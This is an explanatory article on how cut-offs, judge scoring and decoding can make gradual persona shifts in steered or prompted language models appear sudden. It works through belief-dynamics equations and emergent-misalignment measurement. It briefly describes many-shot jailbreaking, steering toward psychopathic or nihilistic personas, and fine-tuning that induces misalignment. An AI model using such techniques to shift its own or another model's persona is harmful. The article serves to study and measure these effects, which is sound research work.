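# How yes-or-no measurements can make gradual persona change in language models look abrupt

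## How a cut-off can turn gradual change into a jump

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. Developers train most such models to answer as a helpful assistant, but the same model can also write as a pirate, a ghost or a villain. In research on these models, a persona is a recurring pattern of traits, self-description and behaviour that a model shows. Several lines of work push models from one persona towards another, and many report a "flip", in which the model keeps its usual character up to some level of pressure and takes on another after a small further increase. The recorded curve may be more abrupt than the change in the model, because a series of yes-or-no verdicts can jump while the underlying probabilities rise steadily. Researchers first worked this out in a separate dispute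 about abilities that models seem to acquire suddenly as they get larger.

### Personas, doses and log-odds

Most chat models show the Assistant persona by default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, trace this persona to post-training, the training that follows initial next-token prediction on a large body of text. They had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an output. The main direction of variation among the roles ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles close to the Assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, at the other. How far a model's activations lie along this direction (their projection) is a graded measure of how Assistant-like the model is at a given moment.

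Researchers can also use such a direction to control the model's behavior. In activation steering, they add a steering vector to the activations while the model generates text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this as v + m·d, where v is the activation, d the direction and m the steering strength. To find d, they subtract the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on a contrasting set. The strength m can take any value, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how next-token probabilities change as m increases. Researchers can vary the amount of other interventions too. Bigelow and colleagues also put up to 128 example answers into the prompt, and Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised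 Finetuning*, measured models after every ten steps of further training.

For a yes-or-no question about the persona, the researcher can read the probability p of the persona-matching answer directly from the model's output. Converting p to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), is often convenient. Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely, about 2.2 at 90 per cent, 4.6 at 99 per cent and −4.6 at 1 per cent. The crossover point is the dose at which log-odds reach zero. If log-odds rise in a straight line with the dose, p follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With a slope of k per unit of dose, p climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over an interval of 4.4/k.

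### What a judge returns

A free-form reply has no such probability, so most persona studies use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's replies.

A judge's crudest output is a binary verdict, such as whether a trait is present or absent. The judge assigns a probability to "yes", and *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies judges of reasoning, describes the sampled yes or no as a one-bit reduction of that probability. If the judge always writes the likelier word, replies with yes-probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. Drawing the verdict at random many times preserves more information, because the share of yeses converges on the probability. Some studies use a few ordered labels. Lu and colleagues, for example, had a judge sort replies into full, partial and absent role-playing.

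A judge that gives each reply a single score from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the possible values. The clearest figures come from work on emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Researchers in this area commonly ask the judge for an alignment score and count a reply as misaligned if it scores below 30. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined one set of 2,100 replies in which the judge gave only ten distinct alignment scores, all multiples of five. With scores spaced this way, raising the cut-off from 30 to 31 reclassifies every reply that scored exactly 30, while lowering it to 26 changes nothing. The study found that the misalignment rate was close to a count of how often the judge gave one particular score, and it used the shift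 in the mean score as its primary statistic for those measurements.

Many evaluators now avoid this rounding by averaging over the judge's token probabilities. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the method, which multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. In its example, a judge that puts 60 per cent on "30" and 40 per cent on "40" yields 34. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the most likely score instead gives quite different distributions the same number. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods on benchmarks where people had marked the better of two answers, and the mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one of the benchmarks, with a nine-point scale, the most likely score produced ties in 17 per cent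 of cases with GPT-4o as judge and in 35 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. The mean has less of an advantage when the judge reasons in writing before it scores, because the reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one number.

Averaging removes the judge's rounding but not the effect of a cut-off that the evaluator applies afterwards. Suppose a judge puts 45 per cent probability on an alignment score of 20 and 55 per cent on 40, and a slightly higher dose reverses these probabilities. The most likely score drops from 40 to 20, while the average falls only from 31 to 29. With a cut-off of 30, the verdict changes from aligned to misaligned whichever of the two scores the evaluator uses.

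The choice of cut-off is largely a matter of convention. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, keep the usual pair, coherence above 50 and alignment below 30, but also test whether their ordering of models holds at misalignment cut-offs from 10 to 50. They cite earlier findings that the reported rate changes substantially when identical outputs are re-scored with other judges or thresholds. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used stored scores to recompute its verdicts at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 without running the judge again, and the direction of the effect held in more than 96 per cent of 75 runs at every setting. The shape of a dose curve is more sensitive to the cut-off than the direction of the effect is, because it depends on where the cut-off falls within the distribution of scores at each dose.

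### The argument about emergent abilities

In the early 2020s several groups reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", meaning that models of increasing size kept failing at a task such as multi-digit arithmetic until, beyond some size, they succeeded. (Emergent misalignment is a different phenomenon, which concerns fine-tuning.) *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested for the reasons it gave.

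A model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues write this error, the per-token cross-entropy, as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of getting a single token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose the task is to produce a number of L digits, one token each, and the score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If errors at different positions are independent, the chance of success is p^L. With L = 5, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy is roughly 3, 8, 17, 33 and 59 per cent, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1−p), falls in equal steps from 2.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, in *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that exact match treats an answer that is off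 by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Exact match bends a smooth curve because it is nonlinear. Other metrics are discontinuous and put a jump in the curve. For example, Multiple Choice Grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 if not. On a question with two options, if the probability p of the correct option rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between p and 1, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues point to two sampling problems in addition to the choice of metric: too few test items to detect the low success rates of small models, and too few large models to trace the upper part of the curve.

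The researchers first tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, four models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When scored by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest sizes. They then rescored the same outputs by counting token edits, the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to reach the right answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test items to measure accuracy more finely. Every model then scored above chance even by exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

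Their other evidence covers more models but is less direct. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. Exact match and Multiple Choice Grade accounted for over 92 per cent of a hand-annotated list of claimed emergent abilities. For LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were public, the jumps under Multiple Choice Grade disappeared under the Brier score. The count of 5 in 39 deserves some caution because it depends on an "emergence score", which divides the total range of performance by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get only 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points. The hand-annotated list and the LaMDA comparison do not depend on that score.

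Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps come from the choice of metric. Both *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) report abrupt patterns that persist under continuous metrics.

In another experiment, which matters a good deal for personas, the researchers trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct images. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric as the share of test images whose error lay below a cut-off c. For suitable values of c, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. This apparent jump came from applying a cut-off to a graded quantity, with no strings of digits involved.

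### From model size to dose

The argument changes in two ways when applied to personas. First, the horizontal axis is a dose (steering strength, number of examples, training steps) instead of model size. This is mostly an advantage, because a researcher can try as many steering strengths as the budget allows, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had only the four GPT-3 models on offer. Second, there is often no single correct answer. The p^L calculation needs a target string, but many different replies would suit an evil character equally well. The autoencoder case still applies, with a trait score in place of the reconstruction error. Zhao (2026) states the general case in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A binary score is the probability that an underlying continuous score exceeds a threshold, and it can change sharply even if the distribution of the underlying score changes smoothly.

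A worked example shows how sharp the jump can be. Suppose a judge scores how strongly each reply expresses a trait, and the evaluator counts the trait as present when the score is above 50. At any given dose, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and each increase in the dose raises the mean score by 10 points. The middle column below gives the share of replies that count as showing the trait. The columns on either side repeat the calculation for replies whose scores vary less and more.

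| Mean trait score | Share above 50, standard deviation 5 | Share above 50, standard deviation 10 | Share above 50, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
| 40 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 70 | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

The trait grows by the same amount at every step, but with a standard deviation (σ) of 10, the share of replies counted as yes rises by 14 points, then 34, then 34, then 14. The curve is steepest where the mean equals the cut-off. There, the share rises by about 0.4/σ for each point of mean score, which is 4 percentage points in the middle column and 8 in the column to its left. If the model gave the same reply every time at a given dose, the results would be a run of noes followed by a run of yeses. The evaluator's choice of cut-off also determines where the apparent flip occurs. With a cut-off of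 40, it would come ten points of mean score earlier in the same replies.

The percentages are still correct. If a reply above 50 would harm somebody, an operator needs to know about the rise from 16 to 84 per cent. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model's character changed abruptly between those two doses. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study measuring whether human judgement has thresholds.

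Cut-offs can also come in layers. Nghiem and colleagues count a reply as misaligned when its alignment score is below 30, and label a training checkpoint "dangerous" when more than 6 per cent of its replies are misaligned. If alignment scores had a standard deviation of 10, a mean of 46 would put 5.5 per cent of replies below 30 and a mean of 45 would put 6.7 per cent there, so a single point of mean score could change the label of the whole model. (Their monitor, sensibly, predicts the continuous rate and applies the 6 per cent line only afterwards.)

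Sampling also creates an apparent jump at the low end of the curve. A behaviour with a probability of 0.5 per cent is absent from 50 independent replies about 78 per cent of the time, since 0.995 to the power 50 is 0.78. If the probability then doubles with each step in dose, to 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent, the chance of seeing no instance in 50 replies falls to 61, 36, 13 and 2 per cent. A typical record would show zero at the low doses and a few cases later, so the behaviour would seem to appear suddenly, although its log-odds had risen by about 0.7 at every step. With 50 replies, the smallest measurable rate above zero is 2 per cent, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent. It takes about 600 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour with a probability of 0.5 per cent at least once.

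Published sample sizes vary a lot. For *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) drew 150 replies to each of eight prompts from every model they fine-tuned. One model, trained on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, gave 918 coherent replies, of which 54 (5.9 per cent) met the criteria for misalignment. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a rate of half a per cent. But Domingues and colleagues note that with so few prompts, estimated rates are sensitive to which ones are used.

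The cut-off and the small sample together hide early change. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, a rise in the mean trait score from 20 to 30 lifts the share of replies above 50 from about 0.1 to 2 per cent, and a sample of 50 replies at the lower dose would include a score above 50 only about one time in fifteen. Graded scores for the same replies, 50 at each dose, would show the ten-point rise at about five times its standard error, so the cut-off discards most of the evidence of early change.

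### Three meanings of "abrupt"

Writers who call a persona change abrupt may mean that the curve is steep, that the change is discontinuous, or that nobody could have predicted it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

A change is steep when most of it happens within a small part of the dose range. Steepness depends on the units of the dose and the scale of the outcome. A line of constant slope in log-odds is a sigmoid in probability, and if the slope is large enough, the sigmoid looks like a jump even without a cut-off. So a steep rise in the frequency of a behaviour can be real.

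A change is unpredictable if nobody could have forecast where it would occur from measurements at lower doses. Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergent abilities by sharpness and unpredictability together, but a change can have one without the other. Bigelow and colleagues describe persona shifts in their experiments as sudden, yet they predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths withheld from the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. Whether a change looks predictable also depends on what is recorded. Suppose that the log-odds of the persona-matching answer are −3, −2 and −1 at doses 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who sees these numbers will guess that the answer becomes more likely than not near dose 4, but someone who sees only the model's likelier answer at each dose has three identical results and no trend to extrapolate.

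The strongest claim is that the change is discontinuous, meaning that the quantity skips the values in between, however closely the researcher spaces the doses. A yes-or-no verdict based on a cut-off is always discontinuous, so the claim matters only for the underlying graded quantity. Two widely spaced doses cannot support it. Suppose a trait appears in 5 per cent of replies at steering strength 1 and in 95 per cent at strength 2. If the log-odds rise in a straight line between them, the trait will appear in about 19, 50 and 81 per cent of replies at strengths 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. If the change is discontinuous, the share at each of those strengths will stay close to either 5 or 95 per cent.

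## Yes-or-no persona questions under examples and steering

A researcher needs closely spaced doses and a graded outcome to tell a steep change from a discontinuous one. Bigelow and colleagues had both in their belief-dynamics experiments. They varied two doses, the number of examples in the prompt and the steering strength, and recorded a probability at every combination. They claim that the two interventions together produce "distinct phases" of behaviour, so that a slight change in either one can set off a sudden and dramatic shift. Readers can check this claim against the equation the researchers published for the probability.

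### Five personas and a grid of doses

The questions come from a large collection of persona statements that Perez and colleagues generated with a language model in 2022. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), which draws on the same collection, gives two examples for agreeableness. One is about the importance of treating people with kindness and respect, and the other is about enjoying confrontations and arguments.

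Bigelow and colleagues chose five sets of 1,000 statements. Three cover the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Earlier researchers had used these three to study many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that overcomes a model's safety training with a long run of examples in the prompt. The other two sets cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks the model whether it would say a given statement, and the model answers Yes or No. Yes matches the persona for half of the statements and No for the other half. A model that always gave the same answer would match the persona exactly half the time, so a rate well above half must come from the content of the statements.

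The researchers wanted the five sets to show the whole curve, so instead of sampling personas at random, they looked for ones that start with a low probability and that models take on almost completely within 128 examples. The results therefore describe characters that a model picks up quickly.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and were repeated on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each example was a question and its persona-matching answer, formatted as an earlier exchange in the conversation. The researchers tested every combination of 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10, spaced 0.1 apart between −1 and 1. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random target statement, and averaged the probability of the persona-matching answer. They calculated this probability from the model's scores for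 the tokens Yes and No, without using a judge. They added the steering vector at a single layer, chosen for each model in a smaller preliminary run, because steering at most other layers had no clear effect.

### From evidence to log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues treat the answer as a choice between two hypotheses: the persona, c, and everything that is not the persona, c′. They call the probability of c the model's "belief" in the persona and assume that it equals the probability of the persona-matching answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a set of examples x are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

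log-odds = log[p(c)/p(c′)] + log[p(x|c)/p(x|c′)]

A lay summary of the work compares the examples to accumulating evidence and describes steering as a nudge to the model's prior tendency. Examples therefore change the second term, and steering changes the first.

For the second term, they assume that an example counts against a hypothesis when its answer does not fit that hypothesis. Every example in these prompts fits the persona. N examples therefore leave the log-likelihood of c at zero and lower that of c′ in proportion to N. If all examples counted equally, the log-odds would rise in a straight line with N. Earlier experiments had found diminishing returns, however, with the contribution of the nth example shrinking as a power law, A·n^(−α). The contributions of the first N examples then add up to approximately

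A·N^(1−α)/(1−α) = γN^(1−α),

where γ stands for A/(1−α) and α lies between 0 and 1.

The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If the persona has a direction d, and other concepts have directions nearly perpendicular to it, then the log-odds can be computed as a weighted sum of the activations, where the weights point along d. Adding m·d to the activations raises this sum by m times the squared length of d, regardless of the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the same linear relationship from a simplified network in which steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor.

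With a for the effect of one unit of steering, and b for the log-odds with no steering and no examples, the complete model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The probability of the persona-matching answer is the sigmoid of this sum, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). (Two intermediate equations in the paper have a stray minus sign inside the sigmoid that contradicts the final equation.) In theory a is the squared length of the persona direction, but an extracted steering vector only approximates that direction, so the researchers estimated a from the data, along with b, γ and α.

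The equation has no term that multiplies m by N, so an extra unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the prompt contains no examples or a hundred.

Setting the log-odds to zero puts the crossover point for a given steering strength at

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

examples. This holds as long as a·m + b is negative. Otherwise steering alone has already brought the log-odds to zero or beyond, and no examples are necessary. A researcher who fixes the number of examples can solve for the strength instead, m* = −(b + γN^(1−α))/a.

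### An illustrative case

With a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 1/2, the log-odds are m − 6 + √N. These values are invented for illustration and do not come from the published fits. Without steering, the crossover is at N = 36, because √36 cancels the −6. A steering strength of 1 moves it to N = 25, and a strength of 2 moves it to N = 16. The table shows the unsteered model as the number of examples grows.

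| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the persona-matching answer | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.00 | 2% | default |
| 16 | −2.00 | 12% | default |
| 25 | −1.00 | 27% | default |
| 35 | −0.08 | 48% | default |
| 36 | 0.00 | 50% | tie |
| 37 | 0.08 | 52% | persona |
| 49 | 1.00 | 73% | persona |
| 64 | 2.00 | 88% | persona |
| 100 | 4.00 | 98% | persona |

The probability rises only from about 0.48 to 0.52 between 35 and 37 examples, but a cut-off at 0.5 changes the result from no to yes. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes more than fifty examples, from about 14 to about 67.

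A logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step doubles the number of examples, can also make the curve look more sudden. In the invented model, N = 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 give probabilities of about 2, 4, 12, 42, 88 and 99.5 per cent, so most of the rise falls within the two steps from 16 to 64. The same model's log-odds form a straight line when plotted against √N. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a logarithmic axis should produce a sudden-looking trend, and they think this helps explain earlier reports of sudden learning from examples.

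### How well the equation fits

The researchers estimated the four constants separately for each persona and model, using 29 of the steering strengths and all 25 example counts, or 725 averages per fit. To test the equation, they left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time, usually three, and predicted the probabilities at those strengths from the remaining data. The average correlation of r = 0.98 is for Llama-3.1-8B, where the predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and both were 0.97 for Gemma.

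Bigelow and colleagues also tested the equation beyond these models and personas. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples, and the correlation was again 0.98. For openness, a positive trait that models show from the start, the correlation was 0.87. For a task without personas, in which the examples attach systematically wrong sentiment labels to sentences about finance, it was 0.96.

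High correlations are easier to get here than they may seem, because much of the grid lies on plateaus near 0 or 1, and almost any curve with its plateaus in the right place will correlate well with the data. For example, a pure step at m = 0 and a sigmoid of slope 2 correlate at about 0.94 over evenly spaced strengths from −3 to 3. An r of 0.98 therefore does not rule out a jump. The crossover correlations do not rule one out either, since a jump can also occur at a predictable place.

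The intermediate measurements are better evidence. The strengths were 0.1 apart, so a jump would leave few average probabilities between the plateaus. The researchers instead report an S-shaped rise between strengths of −3 and 3 on the dark-triad sets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two sets about nihilism.

### The claim of distinct phases

Bigelow and colleagues map the probabilities over the whole grid and find two regions, one where default answers dominate and one where persona-matching answers do. They call the line of crossover points between them a phase boundary, a term from physics. Some property of a material changes abruptly at such a boundary, as the density of water does when it boils.

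Their equation contains no such change, because the log-odds form a tilted plane when plotted against m and N^(1−α). The crossover points form the line where this plane crosses zero, and the plane's slope is the same there as everywhere else. Drawing the boundary where the log-odds reach 2, a probability of 88 per cent, would give a parallel line that divides the map equally well.

The probability changes fastest at the crossover, where its slope with respect to steering strength is a/4. If a is large enough, the rise can fairly be called sudden. With a = 1, as in the invented model, one unit of steering from the crossover raises the probability from 50 to 73 per cent. Whether the shift is sudden therefore depends on the size of a and γ, and drawing a boundary on the map provides no further evidence that it is.

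There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that steering makes the log-odds jump. The layers of these three models compute continuous functions of the activations, so, apart from rounding, a small enough increase in m changes the log-odds of any single prompt only slightly. The curve may still be very steep. Networks that route each token to one of several sub-networks can be an exception, because the route may switch. The number of examples takes only whole values, so we can measure how much each additional example contributes, but the question of continuity does not apply.

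### Greedy decoding

The best defence of the word "sudden" is that a system can turn a gradual change in probability into an abrupt change in text. Greedy decoding, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes as the simplest method without random draws, always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the invented model uses greedy decoding, and Yes and No are its two likeliest tokens. It then always gives the default answer with 35 examples in the prompt and always gives the persona-matching answer with 37. The answer really does switch at log-odds zero, and the system's decoding method sets that threshold, not the evaluator. An operator who wants to know what users will see should therefore score the likelier answer, because the change in probability from 0.48 to 0.52 would be misleading.

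The switch may also change the words that follow, because the model's next probabilities depend on the token just chosen. An explanation that begins with Yes may have little in common with one that begins with No, so a difference of four percentage points can produce quite different replies.

If the system samples instead, the same change in log-odds has a much smaller effect. Many systems divide the model's scores by a setting called temperature, T, before sampling. For a choice between two answers, this divides the log-odds by T. At T = 1, the invented model gives the persona-matching answer 48 per cent of the time with 35 examples and 52 per cent with 37. At T = 0.1, the figures are about 30 and 70 per cent, and as T approaches zero the curve becomes a step. The network computes the same log-odds in each case. Users of the greedy system do see an abrupt change, but the decoder produces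 it, so it is not evidence of a break in how the network represents the persona.

In practice, even with greedy decoding, the same prompt may produce a Yes on one occasion and a No on another when the model is near the crossover. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the other requests a server handles in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can reverse the top two tokens when their scores are close. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports almost no variation with 32-bit numbers but more with the common 16-bit format BF16. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the problem arises only where several tokens have significant probabilities, because the sigmoid amplifies small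 differences in its middle and suppresses them near its ends.

### What averages can hide

A greedy decoder processes one prompt at a time, whereas the belief-dynamics equation describes averages over 100 prompts with different examples and target statements. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. This matters because an average probability of 0.5 could mean that every statement has a probability of 0.5, or that half are near 0 and half near 1.

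Changes in single statements could therefore be much steeper than the published curves. For example, the statements' crossover strengths might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the log-odds of a persona-matching answer to each statement rise by 10 per unit of steering. The probability of a persona-matching answer to a single statement would then go from 10 to 90 per cent within 0.44 units, while the average would take about 1.4 units. Under greedy decoding, each answer would switch at one point, but the share of persona-matching answers across the questionnaire would rise gradually. Most answers would not switch at the average's crossover point.

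Statements differ greatly in how they respond to steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 datasets, many of them from the same collection of persona statements. For each statement, they calculated the log-odds between the two answers, which is the model's score for the matching answer minus its score for the non-matching one. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slopes varied widely in every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, which means that the vector pushed the model away from the trait it was supposed to strengthen. At the low end, the slopes often fell into two separate clusters.

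Part of the variation was unrelated to the trait. Tan and colleagues found that the slope often depended on whether Yes or No was the matching answer, even though they had balanced the two when computing the vectors. This bias can distort an average. For example, if steering brings the log-odds of the matching answer to 2 on statements where Yes matches the persona and to −2 where No does, the average probability is 0.5 even though no statement is near its crossover.

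Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable, using 36 datasets of two-option questions. Steering was more reliable where the activations for matching and non-matching answers were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the network represents the behaviour. These findings are evidence against applying the averaged equation to individual statements. They do not show that the curve for a typical statement is steep, since one slope per statement gives little information about the shape of its curve.

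### Where the equation breaks down

The term a·m cannot describe the effect of steering at every strength. When Bigelow and colleagues steered more strongly, the average probability of the persona-matching answer moved back towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. The strength at which this happened varied by dataset, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was highest for narcissism. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that belief may be linear only within a limited region of the activations.

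The return to 0.5 is hard to interpret because Yes matches the persona on exactly half of the statements. A model that is undecided on every statement averages 0.5, and so does a model that always answers Yes. The default persona has not come back in either case, but anyone who saw only the share of persona-matching answers fall from nearly 100 to 50 per cent might think it had.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied this bend independently in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the psychopathy statements among their tests. For small strengths the log-odds rose in a nearly straight line, as in the belief-dynamics equation, then bent and levelled off. Xu and colleagues describe the whole curve as (a·m + h)·D(m) + b, where h depends on the prompt and D(m) is a factor that shrinks as steering moves the activations away from the region the network handles well. For steering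 vectors computed as a difference of averages, the formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on the psychopathy statements in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. The fitted curve bends smoothly, although the close fit is less impressive than it would be for a straight line because D(m) has several adjustable constants.

Xu and colleagues also tracked the combined probability of Yes and No, which was highest near zero steering and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Log-odds don't capture this decline because they only compare the two answers with each other. Under strong steering, the most likely token may be neither Yes nor No, in which case greedy decoding would not switch from one answer to the other where the log-odds cross zero.

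A smooth curve may also end before the crossover, so that the likelier answer never changes. In a separate comparison of steering methods, Xu and colleagues found that both models scored 50 per cent accuracy on the psychopathy statements without steering. The difference-of-averages vector raised this only to 53 per cent in Gemma and 55 per cent in Qwen, while a vector trained for the task raised it to 97 per cent in both. A score based on the likelier answer doesn't register a shift in log-odds that leaves the answer unchanged, which may partly explain why the difference-of-averages vector did so poorly.

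Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini's answers. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent belief non-linearly, that their method of computing the vector may have failed, or that the model may have no distinct behaviour for the vector to capture. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found curved representations in Llama-3.2 on a task in which the model infers the mean and spread of a series of numbers. If personas have a similar geometry, the straight line in m is only a local approximation.

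The persona experiments distinguish only between the persona and everything else. If steering lowers the log-odds of psychopathic answers, the model may have returned to the Assistant persona or moved to a third character, and these measurements cannot show which. The questions also cover only what a model says about itself in one word. Steering can produce S-shaped curves in free-text replies too, but those replies have no single pair of tokens to compare.

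## Steered traits judged present or absent

When a steered model writes freely, researchers usually ask a judge whether each reply shows the trait, then plot the share of yes answers against steering strength. For example, in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered models towards traits such as humour, creativity and truthfulness and used language-model classifiers to label the replies. Based on the curves, they assumed that the share follows a tanh function, which is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. They reasoned that the effect grows in proportion to the strength until almost every reply shows the trait, or almost none does.

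*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Magamed Taimeskhanov, Samuel Vaiter and Damien Garreau) derives this curve from a simplified language model and compares it with verdicts on real models. Its theory describes the token probabilities behind the verdicts, so it can show how much of an apparent onset comes from the yes-or-no label.

### Concepts as sets of tokens

The simplified model's vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping sets of tokens of equal size, each standing for one concept. In the researchers' toy example, the sets are three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. A context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may belong to another. A token z has probability a after a context of its own concept and a smaller probability b after any other context.

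The network turns the context into a list of numbers, h, and then multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for every token. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Training can set h freely for each context, whereas a real transformer has to compute it through many layers. The researchers also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

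The steering vector is again a difference of averages, here between the values of h for contexts from the target concept and for an equal number of other contexts. The second group may express the opposite concept or a random mixture. The scoring step is linear, so adding m times this vector to h adds m times a fixed amount to each token's score. Apart from a constant that all tokens share, that amount is

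M(z) = (average of log p(z) after target contexts) − (average of log p(z) after the other contexts).

The researchers call M(z) the log-odds of the token, but it compares the token's probability in two groups of contexts, unlike the standard log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). For a token of the target concept, M(z) equals log(a/b), which is always positive, and for all other tokens it is zero or negative. A word 2.7 times as probable after evil texts as after the comparison texts has an M(z) of about 1.

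### How token probabilities change

Steering at strength m multiplies each token's probability by e^(m·M(z)), and the softmax then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(z, m) = p(z, 0)·e^(m·M(z)) / S(m).

Here S(m) is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary. It is the same for every token, so it cancels from the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is

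log[p(z, m)/p(z′, m)] = log[p(z, 0)/p(z′, 0)] + m·[M(z) − M(z′)].

This is a straight line in m with slope M(z) − M(z′), so the model does not change abruptly at the strength where z overtakes z′. The slope follows from the token frequencies in the training data, so this proof, unlike the derivation by Bigelow and colleagues, does not assume that concept directions are nearly perpendicular.

Individual probabilities take less simple paths because the tokens compete for a fixed total. Suppose that only three tokens can follow a prompt. The word "pleasant" has M = 0, and two words belong to the target concept, "deadly" with M = 1 and "murderous" with M = 1.5. With invented starting probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the formula gives:

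| Steering strength | "pleasant" | "deadly" | "murderous" | Both target words | Log-odds of a target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 2 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 31% | 69% | 99.2% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% | 99.95% | 7.7 |

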